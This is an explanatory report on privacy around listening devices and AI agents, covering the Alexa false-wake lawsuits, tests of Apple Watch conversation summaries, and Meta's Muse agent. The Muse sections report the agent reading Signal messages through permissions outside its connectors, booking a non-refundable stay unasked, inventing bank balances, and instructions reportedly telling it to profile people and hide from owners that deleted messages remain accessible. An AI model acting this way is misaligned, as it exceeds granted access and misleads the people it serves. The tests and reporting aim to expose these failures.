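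Lasnik's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of March 31, 2026, includes figures on how often Alexa records by accident. An Alexa device checks for the wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wrongly wakes about once per million checks. That is about 2.4 misactivations a month, consistent with the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three per device. About one recording in a hundred is accidental, and accidental recordings have totaled hundreds of millions since Alexa's launch.

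Amazon's staff called accidental recordings "exceedingly rare" in internal documents, but the company declined to call them even "very rare" in public because most owners would eventually experience one. Both judgments make sense, since one error per million decisions still produces nearly 30 accidental recordings a year in an average home with one device.

These figures are far lower than the roughly 18 to 36 misactivations a month estimated from the 2020 laboratory tests for one of the most error-prone speakers. Amazon's average includes devices in quiet rooms and wake words that cause fewer errors, and it may miss mistakes that Amazon never identified. But the plaintiffs had an incentive to use the highest figure they could find in the documents, so one to three a month is probably the best public estimate for a typical Alexa device.

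Alexa's registered owners lost their case despite the documents. Lasnik dismissed their claim that Amazon had deceived them, because Amazon had disclosed that false wakes happen. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that Amazon's statements about keeping accidental recordings had been misleading for a time, and that it had not always deleted recordings on request. The claim still failed because the owners offered no evidence that they had read the statements, and none said they had tried to delete anything. Amazon also showed, without contradiction, that nobody had reviewed the false-wake recordings linked to their accounts.

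In April 2026 the owners asked Lasnik to reinstate their claim. In the latest reported step, Amazon urged him on May 15 not to. According to ConsumerAffairs, Amazon contends that there is no evidence Alexa ever captured any plaintiff's "conversation".

A separate class action in Illinois concerns the voiceprints that Alexa uses to tell speakers apart. It covers about 1.2 million users, according to Top Class Actions (2026). *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), last updated on October 7, 2026, reports that the parties had not settled and had a mediation session scheduled for October 29.

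### Consent in a shared home

Three people who live with an Alexa device registered by someone else can still pursue wiretapping claims over false wakes. Amazon argued that whoever registers a device accepts its terms on behalf of everyone who uses it. Judge Lasnik rejected this, reasoning that people who use an appliance someone else bought don't necessarily know about the contract behind it.

Lasnik looked instead at what each person had done and known. Michael McNealy bought an Alexa device with his wife and authorised her to set it up for both of them. He was therefore bound by the terms she accepted, and he lost his claim. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband bought and set up theirs, apparently without involving her. She had created a voice profile and knew that Alexa answered to its wake word, but Lasnik did not think this proved she knew it could record conversations by accident. Her claim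 over the earlier recordings survived.

Tesoriero's claim over recordings made after she sued failed. By then she clearly knew about false wakes and continued to live with the device, which Lasnik treated as implied consent under Washington law. This rule makes some sense for lawsuits, since someone who knows about a recorder and keeps talking has accepted a risk, but it gives the least protection to the people who learn the most about their devices. It is much weaker as an account of free choice, because Tesoriero's alternatives were to persuade her husband to unplug the speaker, watch what she said at home, or move out.

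A jury may still have to decide whether Amazon recorded people intentionally by selling devices it knew would sometimes record by accident. Amazon also argues that many false-wake clips are too short or garbled to count as conversations. Lasnik thought this might be true of some clips, but that someone would have to examine each one to tell.

### The setting that Amazon withdrew in 2025

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Their device then converted requests to text itself and sent Amazon only the text, as Jennifer Pattison Tuohy explained in TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*. According to SecurityWeek, the option was available only in the US, on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, with the device set to English.

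*Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon emailed owners who had the setting switched on to tell them it would stop working. In an email quoted by KIRO 7, Amazon said this was because it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It added that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting. That figure is a poor measure of demand if it counts all Alexa customers, because most of them may never have owned a device that offered the setting.

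Echo speakers still waited for a wake word, so some headlines were wrong to announce that Amazon would now receive everything people said near one. Amazon automatically switched the affected owners to "Don't save recordings", a setting under which it processes the audio and then deletes it. With that setting they lost Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*.

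The two settings require different amounts of trust. A researcher could have checked the old setting by watching the home network, since audio produces far more traffic than text. Nobody outside Amazon can check that it deletes audio from its servers, and the FTC had accused it of deletion failures less than two years before. The old setting also kept background voices in the house when the speaker activated by mistake.

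Amazon's reason for why the new Alexa needs the cloud doesn't explain why people content with the old Alexa had to send their audio there too. Maintaining a separate system for so few customers would have cost money, though.

With this change, Amazon withdrew the conditions under which people had consented. Someone who bought an Echo Dot because it could keep her voice recordings at home had agreed to send Amazon only text. When that stopped being possible, she could accept the new terms or stop using a speaker she had already paid for. Amazon emailed her, but it had no account through which to tell the other people in her home, who might have relied on the same setting. Updates can also improve privacy, as Apple's did when it moved some of Siri's processing onto the device, but in both cases the company decides. Consent given at setup can't cover changes that haven't been announced, so a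 company that takes consent seriously would ask again and let owners who refuse keep the old arrangement.

### Police and court demands

Investigators can also obtain stored recordings. The best-known case began in November 2015, when Victor Collins was found dead in a hot tub at James Bates's home in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder, seized his Echo and served Amazon with a warrant for its recordings. Amazon handed over account details but fought the demand for audio. In February 2017 it argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers people's questions to Alexa and Alexa's answers, so the police should have to show a compelling need.

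The court never ruled on that argument. Bates agreed to the release, and Amazon gave the recordings to prosecutors in March 2017. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge later that year, saying the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation. Bates could consent because the account was his, but an accidental recording from that evening could have included any of his guests, and nobody needed their consent to release it.

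What police can obtain depends on what the company keeps, so owners who choose not to save recordings leave much less behind.

Civil courts can demand recordings too. In the Google Assistant case, both sides needed to know how often the software had woken by mistake, but Google had no automatic way to separate the opening of a query from the rest. In October 2022 a magistrate judge therefore ordered Google to give the plaintiffs' side every sampled query in full, including any private speech recorded by accident (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Kumandan et al v. Google LLC et al*, 2022).

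## Tests of watches and wearables that listen all day

Police and courts can demand only recordings that somebody has kept. Apple designed its newest watches to process conversation all day without keeping audio, so it tells owners there is "no recording to share, forward, or produce". The watches still produce written summaries, and a journalist who wore one of the watches in November 2026 found other people's private conversations in the summaries.

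### How Apple describes Live Rewind and Siri Recap

Apple announced the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 on September 9, 2026, with a group of four features called Audio Intelligence. Two of them recognise songs and sounds such as sirens, and have caused little argument. Of the other two, Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of conversation as text, and Siri Recap summarises conversations throughout the day. Apple released both to developers in beta on November 3, and had given no date for a full release by early December.

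Live Rewind uses a buffer, as a smart speaker does. Sound from the microphone goes into the Secure Exclave, an isolated part of the chip. Apple says that the owner, the apps, the operating system and Apple itself cannot read it. Snell (2026) explains in *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* that when the wearer double-presses the watch's dial, the watch sends the audio to the owner's iPhone, which returns the text. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. In either case, the text goes to Apple's servers.

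Siri Recap takes more steps:

1. A small AI model on the watch checks whether anyone nearby is speaking, without transcribing anything.
2. If it detects a conversation, audio enters the watch's Secure Exclave, which encrypts it and sends it to a matching Secure Exclave on the iPhone.
3. The iPhone transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, removing filler words, repetition and signs of tone but keeping the topics. Both devices delete the audio.
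4. The iPhone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute. This is Apple's form of confidential computing, meaning cloud processing in sealed hardware that the operator cannot see into.
5. The servers write the summary, send it back and delete their copy. The Siri app stores the summary, and any copies on the owner's other devices travel with end-to-end encryption.

Some context goes to the servers with the text, including calendar entries, whatever media is playing and rough locations such as "home" or "grocery store", according to *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, a blog post by a forensic analyst who read Apple's privacy paper. The analyst expects that anyone searching one of these watches for evidence would find only the text its owner had kept, and no audio. If so, the design is an improvement on a smart speaker that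 sends audio clips to a company's servers.

The first step matters most to bystanders, and accounts of it differ. Snell writes that the small model checks whether the wearer is part of the conversation. But Apple's paper, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, describes a test that "simply detects whether a conversation has started". If that is right, strangers' speech can pass the first check, and any preference for the wearer's own conversations takes effect only after the watch has captured that speech.

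Both features are off by default. The owner can schedule Siri Recap by time or place, for example only at work, or switch it on and off manually. The app deletes summaries after one, three or seven days unless the owner saves them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). As of November 2026, the features worked only in English, and Apple did not offer them in the European Union or China.

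Apple also bars anyone under 18 from using them. The rule applies only to the wearer, so a parent's watch can still summarise what a child says at dinner.

### What people nearby can notice

When the wearer activates Live Rewind, the watch plays a chime, even in silent mode or with headphones connected. It also shows an animation and a microphone symbol. Nick Heer, whose reaction Tsai (2026) included in *Audio Intelligence*, suspected in September that the watch would listen in the background all along and alert people only once the wearer asked for the text. Apple's description of the buffer supports his suspicion. The chime sounds only after people's last 15 seconds of speech have become text, when it is too late for them to hold anything back. The reporter who tested the beta also found that people in mid-conversation sometimes didn't hear the chime, and in one café he couldn't hear it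 himself.

Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal. Gizmodo pointed out in September that Apple had promised a chime for Live Rewind but had not specified one for Siri Recap. When a scheduled session starts or stops, the watch notifies only the wearer, who set the schedule.

Most of the other protections Apple lists for bystanders affect what a summary contains but don't let people choose whether they appear in it. Siri Recap doesn't label speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B". Apple also designed it to leave out hateful language, financial data, government identity numbers and passwords, but warns that the filter may miss some. Apple's examples of what the filter removes don't include health information.

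Leaving out speakers' names protects strangers better than it protects friends and family. In a two-person home, the wearer knows that anything she didn't say came from the other person. At work, she could usually check her calendar to see who was in the meeting.

Siri Recap also pauses while the wearer is listening to something through headphones or has noise cancellation on. This is a sensible guess about when the wearer isn't in a conversation, but it means that a nearby stranger's privacy can depend on whether the wearer is playing music.

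Apple asks wearers to "consider those around you" where conversations might be private. Glenn Fleishman of Six Colors took the need for this warning as the surest sign that Apple shouldn't release the features in their current form. That conclusion seems hasty, since people with cameras need the same advice. But people can usually see a camera pointed at them and object, while only the wearer knows that Siri Recap is in use.

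### A long weekend with Siri Recap

Joseph Cox, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, installed the beta software in late November 2026 and wore a Series 12 throughout the Thanksgiving weekend. He set Siri Recap to listen all day, its most intrusive setting.

On the Monday after the holiday, Cox took the watch to a café and chatted with the barista. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared on his watch and phone, including how the barista had bought a video game cheaply. Cox then sat in a corner and typed while the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. The summary included personal details that Cox had not consciously heard.

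At Cox's home, the watch had summarised his partner's therapy session, including specifics of what was said, and parts of a phone call his partner took in another room. His partner read the therapy summary and told him it didn't accurately reflect the conversation. Cox noticed errors in other summaries too.

Cox's chat with the barista is the kind of conversation Apple built the feature for, because Cox took part in it. Nothing went wrong technically, even though the barista knew nothing about the feature.

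The other customers' conversations are harder to reconcile with Apple's account. Apple says Siri Recap takes notes on "your conversations" and prioritises these over conversations between people passing by. Cox concludes, "That isn't the reality." But he was sitting in silence, so the feature had no conversation of his to prioritise. When he asked Apple about the result, the company repeated that the feature summarises the speech most audible to the wearer, such as a lecturer's in an otherwise quiet room, a description that also fits a barista talking across a quiet café.

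So the café test contradicts the impression that Apple's wording gives, but it didn't test the narrower claim that the software prioritises the wearer's own conversations. That distinction doesn't help Apple much, because the software may well summarise strangers' conversations when the wearer isn't in one, and people spend a lot of time in cafés, trains and waiting rooms without talking.

The phone call is more troubling because the speaker had gone into another room. It too may have been the most audible speech in a quiet home, but few people would say the wearer was participating in a call on the other side of a wall. The therapy session shows that the content filter does little for medical privacy. A list of forbidden items such as card numbers can't catch a private story told in ordinary words, and a therapy session consists mostly of such stories.

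### How far the tests can be trusted

Cox has shown that a beta version of Siri Recap could capture and summarise conversations its wearer took no part in, and did so in more than one place within a few days. Apple didn't dispute this in its reply.

Cox doesn't say how many conversations took place within range, so his trial can't show what share of them the watch summarised. An owner who limits the feature to her working hours would capture much less of her family's conversation, though perhaps more of her colleagues'. Apple may also change the software before its full release. A reporter also naturally gives more attention to the therapy session than to the hours when the watch noted only what he planned to cook.

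The evidence about errors is also limited. Cox's partner had been in the therapy session and could judge the summary better than anyone except the therapist, but without a recording, could check it only from memory. Wearers also can't test Apple's claims about deleted audio, because they can't inspect the hardware and servers involved.

IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), a reprint of a CNN reporter's test, also found that the summaries can get private chats wrong. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness.

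MacRumors' complaint and Cox's can both be right. If a summary doesn't identify speakers, the owner can't find out which colleague promised to send the figures by Friday, which is probably what she wanted it for. She can still learn a good deal about a stranger's family from it. Apple could therefore make summaries less useful to the owner without making them much less intrusive for everyone else.

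Inexpensive laboratory tests could answer most of the open questions. Researchers could play scripted conversations at measured distances from the watch, with the wearer talking in some runs and silent in others, and record which conversations appeared in the summaries. This would give them a capture rate, properly test Apple's priority claim and let them check the summaries for errors against the script. The smart-speaker experiments of 2020 used much the same method.

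### Bee, Plaud and Granola

Apple entered this market late, and its features keep less data than some alternatives do. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* contrasts them with the many AI gadgets that record entire conversations.

The closest comparison is Amazon's Bee, which TechRadar describes as a microphone on a smart band that captures and summarises conversations. When Amazon agreed to buy the company in July 2025, Bee's stated policy was to discard audio once it had a transcript. In November 2026, Klosowski wrote in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* that Bee devices "can record and transcribe everything". Even if Bee still discards the audio, a full transcript exposes far more than Apple's summary does, because it preserves what people said, including the asides that a summary would drop.

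Plaud makes small recorders that people can wear as a pendant or clip to their clothes. The wearer starts each recording, and the device saves the audio for playback. For a bystander, a recording is worse than a summary if it leaks, because it is hard to deny words recorded in one's own voice. A recording is better if the software misreports what somebody said, because people can check what was actually said. Apple's design has the opposite advantage and drawback. If the summary of the therapy session had caused a quarrel, neither side could have checked it.

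Granola, an app that turns conversations into notes, needs no special device. As of 2025 it kept the transcript of a meeting and discarded the audio. Unlike some rival note-takers, it didn't join video calls as a visible participant, so the other people on a call had no sign of it unless the user told them. Cox reports that technology workers around San Francisco use such apps at work, in bars and on dates. He also cites a *New York Times* story about a man in finance who left his phone face down on the table during dates and uploaded the transcripts to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

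Makers of these products tend to leave consent to their customers. Plaud tells users to obtain whatever consent the law requires before they record, and Bee makes the wearer liable for data about children, according to the forensic analyst's post. The analyst found nothing comparable in Apple's paper. Telling customers to ask permission is better than saying nothing, but the company loses nothing if they fail to ask and can't know whether they did.

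The products also differ in who can read the results. Apple says it can't read Siri Recap summaries, and it has published enough about its servers for outside researchers to check part of that claim. The analyst notes that most makers of AI wearables have not made such checks possible, so their customers have to rely on a privacy policy.

For bystanders, the reader who matters most is usually the wearer. A barista probably has little to fear from an Apple engineer, but he might mind a regular customer, or his manager, having notes on what he said to someone else. Encryption doesn't protect him from that, because the wearer can decrypt the notes. Siri Recap users can also export summaries to other apps, where Apple's deletion periods no longer apply.

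### Privacy for the owner and for everyone else

Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that technology companies used to present privacy as a personal choice but now sell devices that let one person choose for everybody nearby. He told the security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, that privacy is "a collective effort" that depends on social contracts as well as individual decisions. Whittaker adds that Apple hasn't explained how anyone can opt out of its customers' summaries.

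Apple's safeguards don't address this objection, because nearly all of them protect the summary after the watch has made it. They keep out thieves, Apple's staff and anyone else who might want the owner's data. This also gives some protection to people who would have preferred not to be in the summary, but they still have no choice about being included.

Apple's defenders also have a good case. In its September announcement, Apple (2026) presented the features as a way to remember "key moments" from conversations, with accessibility built in. Someone with a failing memory could retrieve a doctor's instructions, and someone who is hard of hearing could use Live Rewind to catch a missed sentence without asking a friend to repeat it. *Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap sound creepy* (Hardy, 2026) argues that the features aren't the obvious privacy violations they appear to be.

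The defenders can also point out that people have always been free to write down what others tell them without asking permission. A Siri Recap summary doesn't label speakers and is gone within a week unless the owner saves it, whereas a diary names them and may last for decades. If the diary is acceptable, it's not obvious why the summary isn't.

This comparison works fairly well for conversations that the wearer takes part in, because the other person chose to tell her something and knows that she may remember it or repeat it. But the scale is different. Em, a privacy technologist whom Whittaker also interviewed, accepts that anyone could take notes on every conversation, but objects that the watch makes this normal "at all time and in every context". Hardly anyone keeps such notes by hand, because it takes effort, and people have come to rely on most of their conversations going unrecorded.

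The comparison with a diary fails for conversations that the wearer only sits near. Cox could not have written down what he had not noticed. To take notes on the barista's other customers, he would have had to eavesdrop on purpose, which most people consider rude and which the customers might have spotted. Siri Recap produced those notes while he was busy with something else.

It also matters less here than Apple's defenders suggest that the company stores no audio. A blogger known as Dr. Drang, quoted by Tsai, asked whether a transcription isn't a type of saving, and Cox called it disingenuous of Apple to say that the features "do not create audio recordings" when they capture audio and then delete it. Whether this legally counts as recording varies by place. The label hardly matters to the customers in the café, because deleting the audio didn't restore the control they lost over their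 holiday plans when the text reached a stranger's phone.

People also disagree about how Apple's entry will affect the market. If people buy an Apple Watch instead of a gadget that stores whole conversations, bystanders are better off. But Whittaker expects Apple's example to encourage other companies to copy the idea with weaker protection. Nobody can measure either effect yet, but Apple's sales support Whittaker's concern. Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, and although few of them can run the new features, many future buyers will get the option without having shopped for a recording device.

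An opt-out for bystanders would be hard to build. To leave a particular person out of every summary, the watch would have to recognise her, probably by her voice, so Apple or the wearer would need a voiceprint from someone who wanted to give them no data. A simpler measure that needs no voiceprint would be a light or sound when Siri Recap starts, so that people nearby could ask the wearer to turn it off. Some wearers would find these requests awkward, but the signal would give bystanders a choice they don't currently have.

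Apple could also have the watch discard any conversation in which the wearer hasn't spoken. Siri can already check for its owner's voice, so this looks technically feasible. Owners would lose summaries of lectures unless they temporarily turned the restriction off. People who are hard of hearing would lose very little, because Live Rewind works separately and only when they ask for it. Someone with a poor memory would still get notes on her own conversations if she spoke during them. The change would have kept the café's other customers and his partner's phone call and therapy session out of Cox's summaries, but his chat with the barista would still have been included.

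## Field reports on phone agents reading private messages

Phone agents can read messages that other people have sent to the phone's owner. Most of the public evidence about agents on real devices concerns Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the US on September 8, 2026. By mid-November it had more than 10 million downloads, and some of Meta's employees had complained that it was reading messages they never meant to share. Whether they had given it permission depends on how an agent accesses messages.

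### Six ways to reach a message

The most visible way for an agent to get access to private messages is through a connector, which links it to an online account. For example, the owner signs in to her email provider and sees a page listing what the agent may do, such as read and send mail. The connector usually gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, including emails people sent her ten years ago, though she may be thinking only of this week's appointments. It also works while her phone is off, because the agent fetches the mail from the provider.

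Muse needs to connect to email, calendars, and financial, health and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that Meta stores the data and login credentials for these services on a computer in its cloud that only the owner's agent can reach. OpenAI's Dots, a rival set of personal agents, also work through accounts the user connects, Fortune reported in December 2026.

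App functions give an assistant narrower access. An app's developer chooses which actions, such as "find a booking", to offer through the operating system, and an assistant can use these without seeing the rest of the app. The phone's owner often sees only the result or a request to confirm it, so she may not know which of her apps take part. Apple and Google have both built such systems for their assistants.

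Notification access lets an app read the alerts that other apps show. On Android, the phone's owner turns it on in the settings, after a warning that the app will be able to read all notifications, including contact names and message text. The permission normally covers every app on the phone, including any installed later. It doesn't let the app open old conversations or read more of a message than the alert contains, but the text in the alert is already decrypted.

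A notification also creates a second copy of the message outside the messaging app. 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* describes how the FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after Signal was deleted, because the phone had kept them in its notification database. Apple has fixed the bug, and the case did not involve AI agents.

Accessibility permission is broader still. It exists for software such as screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people and help them operate apps. On a Mac, the owner sees a request to let the program control the computer and must then turn on a switch in the settings. The program can then read text in other apps' windows, click and type. An owner who grants this so that an agent can fill in a form also enables it to open her chats.

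On a Mac, an agent needs a separate screen recording permission to take screenshots. Screenshots show it whatever is on the screen, including both sides of an open conversation.

The last way an agent can read messages is through files. Apple's Messages app keeps its history in a database on the Mac, and a program with Full Disk Access, another macOS setting, can read it along with data from Mail and other apps. This can expose years of conversation at once, while a screenshot shows only one screen. Walsh (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* that OpenAI has a ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages that uses macOS permissions to read private conversations.

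Built-in assistants can use some of the same data without asking for these permissions the way an outside app must, because the company that makes the assistant also makes the rules. In September 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI with iOS 27, the latest iPhone software. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, explains that enabling it merges Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search tool, so pulling down on the screen to look for an app now also invokes Siri.

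Siri AI can also read the screen, using a feature called Onscreen Awareness, and Google's Gemini has a similar one called screen context. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) notes that as of November 29, screen context worked only in English and Siri AI did not support Chinese. A correspondent's exposure therefore depends partly on which languages these products support, and that can change with any update.

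Grush (2026) writes in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse* that Gemini's agent features mostly work within Google's own services or similar tools, while Muse has much deeper control over the system and its apps and can run in the background around the clock.

| Agent | Reported ways of obtaining data | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | App functions, search of the phone's contents, reading the screen | September to November 2026 |
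| Gemini on Android | Google's own services, app functions, reading the screen | October to November 2026 |
| Muse | Connectors; notification access on Android; accessibility and screenshots on a Mac; message files on a Mac with Full Disk Access | September to November 2026 |
| Dots | Accounts the user connects | December 2026 |
| Doubao phone assistant | Reading the screen and operating apps with system-level permissions | December 2025 |

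The table is probably incomplete. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, complains of a "significant lack of documentation" about how these agents work. Her engineers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS to find out what happens when an AI system reads an app's data. Signal has a stake in the matter, but if its security specialists needed forensic work to learn this, an ordinary owner is unlikely to learn it from a setup screen.

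### The internal posts about Muse

On November 18, 2026, Reuters published Katie Paul's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, an investigation based on more than two dozen posts that Meta employees had written for colleagues. Paul reports that many of the posts came from a group where staff flag problems to the team building Muse.

One employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to reply to a Signal message from her sister. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps" and didn't recall being asked. A colleague replied that he had also received unsolicited chats about apps he hadn't connected, and had then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

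Other posts described messages that seemed to belong to somebody else. Muse had been giving one employee regular updates on tides and fishing weather when it added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it. "I'm afraid it's sending other's bank info to me," he wrote. Colleagues received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table in what one employee called "not my conversation". Another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

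The posts are fairly good evidence that these things appeared on employees' screens. The employees were writing to the people who could fix the product and had no obvious reason to embarrass their own company. But the group was for reporting problems, and Reuters presumably picked the more striking posts. Nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse without incident, so the posts can't show how often these problems occur.

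The reports also mix two different failures. In the Signal case, the complaint is that Muse could read a real message it shouldn't have had access to. In the bank case, it isn't clear that the information was real.

### Reproducing the Signal case

Reuters passed a description of the Signal post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Together they tried to get Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

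Muse succeeded on an Android phone by using notification access, as the employees had described, and on an Apple laptop by combining the accessibility and screenshot permissions. In both cases it bypassed the "Connector" tool, Meta's own mechanism for linking apps, and relied on permissions that the testers had granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

The iPhone result is consistent with iOS's restrictions: Apple gives outside apps no general way to read other apps' alerts or operate their screens, so there was probably nothing for Muse to use. Muse's reach therefore depended heavily on what each operating system allows. Siri AI may still be able to read Signal messages on an iPhone, since it comes from Apple and has its own access to the screen.

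Meta assures users that they have full control over which apps they connect, but the list of connected apps is only a useful control if Muse can't access apps any other way. Muse could bypass the connectors and read messages from Signal, even though an owner who checked the list would not have found Signal on it.

The tests reproduced only part of what the employee reported. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, whereas she received a reminder she hadn't requested. The tests therefore showed that Muse could access the messages on two of the three systems, but her post remains the evidence that it did so without being asked. Reuters also doesn't say how many attempts the testers made. One success proves that access is possible, but a failure on the iPhone is weaker evidence that it is impossible there, because a different request might have worked.

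Signal took part in testing a product made by Meta, which owns Signal's competitor WhatsApp. This would have been a serious weakness if Meta had disputed the result, but Meta's reply focused on the permissions.

### Meta's reply

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) quotes a more detailed statement from the company. Meta said that any Android app can request notification access, but users have to opt in. On a Mac, it said, they have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm their choice in the settings. Meta added that its employees have access to different versions of Muse than the public does.

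This is hard to reconcile with the employee's report that notification access was on "by default". Android doesn't normally let an app give itself that permission, so he may have meant that Muse's setup routinely asks everyone for it. In that case, both accounts are true, and the owner pressed a button without understanding that she was handing over her Signal messages. The staff versions may also have behaved differently, but that can't explain the successful tests unless the testers at Signal and AI Now somehow had staff versions too.

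Meta is right that notification access isn't specific to Muse. Smartwatch apps have used it for years to show messages on the wrist. But a smartwatch owner knows the watch will display her alerts because she bought it for that purpose, and the software generally doesn't determine on its own that she should reply to her sister.

### Real or invented bank balances

Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to other people or Muse had made them up. Roberts said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or false information generated by the AI model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Ma states more firmly that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but does not explain who confirmed this or how.

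Early in November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. The agent seemed to be responding to these prompts by inventing things to mention. He wrote that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety", and that some users had also received updates on Bitcoin balances. This explanation is plausible because a model told to come up with something useful for its owner could easily make up a bank update when it has nothing to report.

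The exact figures are not evidence against this, because a language model can produce $2,722.58 as easily as "about $3,000", and Capital One and Charles Schwab are common names in American text. Muse's design is also supposed to make a leak between accounts difficult, because each owner's agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer in Meta's data centres.

But an isolated machine can't prevent every mix-up. The company still has to send each message to the right person, and a fault in that shared part of the system could send someone's real balance to a stranger. Employees worried about this, and one post raised a "possible cross-account context leak". Roberts also said "many" of the messages were hallucinations, so some may not have been.

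Meta could settle the question by searching its records for any customer whose linked accounts held those two balances on that day, and letting an outside auditor check the search. It doesn't appear to have published anything like this. For now, invention looks like the more likely explanation, mainly because it accounts for the whole pattern of odd messages, but a leak remains possible.

Muse exposed nobody's finances if it invented the balances, but if they were real, the account owner has lost control of information he gave to his bank and may not know it.

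### The columnist's Mac

The most serious accusation against Muse comes from Jason Aten, a columnist for the American business magazine *Inc.*, who reported in September 2026 that it had read and synchronised private messages on his Mac although he had denied it access. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reports that Muse uploaded past and present messages to Meta's cloud. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* calls the incident a reason not to trust AI agents.

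Meta denied it. According to Walsh, the company said Muse can read Apple Messages only if the Mac's Full Disk Access is on and the owner has activated the Messages integration. Aten disputed this. Begeek's *Muse de Meta accusé d’avoir lu des messages privés* (2026) observed that Meta's harder task was convincing people, given its record on personal data.

Both sides could be sincere. Aten might have granted Full Disk Access without realizing it covered Messages, or refused one request and accepted a similar one. Software can also fail to apply a setting without its developers knowing.

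Meta's answer covers only one way of reading messages on a Mac, through the files. In November, Reuters' testers found that Muse could read a different app's messages through accessibility and screenshots, which don't require Full Disk Access. An owner could therefore refuse the Messages integration and still leave Muse able to read her chats off the screen. Meta's answer could be true and not rule this out. This possibility only partly fits Aten's case, because a large upload of old messages looks more like a copied database than a series of screenshots.

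Nobody seems to have reproduced what Aten described. The most useful evidence would come from comparing the Mac's record of the permissions Muse held that day with Meta's server logs. Muse's statements to him about its own behaviour would be much less useful, because the agent could evidently give false answers with confidence.

His claim nonetheless had consequences. In November, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over agents' use of their data.

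### Meta's security post and TIME's documents

Meta had described Muse's protections in a blog post. According to SiliconANGLE, Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in the post that the virtual machine keeps trusted data away from the internet and from the part of the agent that can act. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse, and checks that policies authorise everything going out. Meta promises in its announcement that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

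If this works as described, it protects customers against an agent that sends their data to a stranger or a criminal. It doesn't address the Signal case, because Sentinel checks only what the agent sends out, and the employee's sister would object to Muse retrieving the message in the first place. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so a message it retrieves from a phone has presumably left the phone before Sentinel has anything to check.

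Meta can also read what is on the machine. Walsh reports that the company admits this, and that it launched Muse without the promised encryption, which would keep even Meta out. When Muse launched, Paul reported that Meta planned an encrypted version for later in 2026. She also reported that Meta used people's interactions to train its models unless they opted out. Meta says it removes identifying information before training.

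An investigation by TIME examined Muse's internal instructions. According to Walsh's summary of it, the instructions direct Muse to update profiles of people and their relationships every hour, covering interests, disputes, alliances and how people communicate. The profiles include people who have never installed Muse. They also direct it to identify what its owner wants, predict intentions she hasn't expressed and record which prompts influence her most. If she asks Muse to forget something, the original messages may remain accessible, and the instructions discourage Muse from telling her so.

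Walsh is hostile to Muse, calling it "a commercial surveillance network disguised as an AI assistant" and advising readers to assume the worst. The instructions are better evidence than his commentary, but they are evidence only of what Meta's developers wanted the software to do, not of how accurate the profiles are or whether anyone at Meta looks at them.

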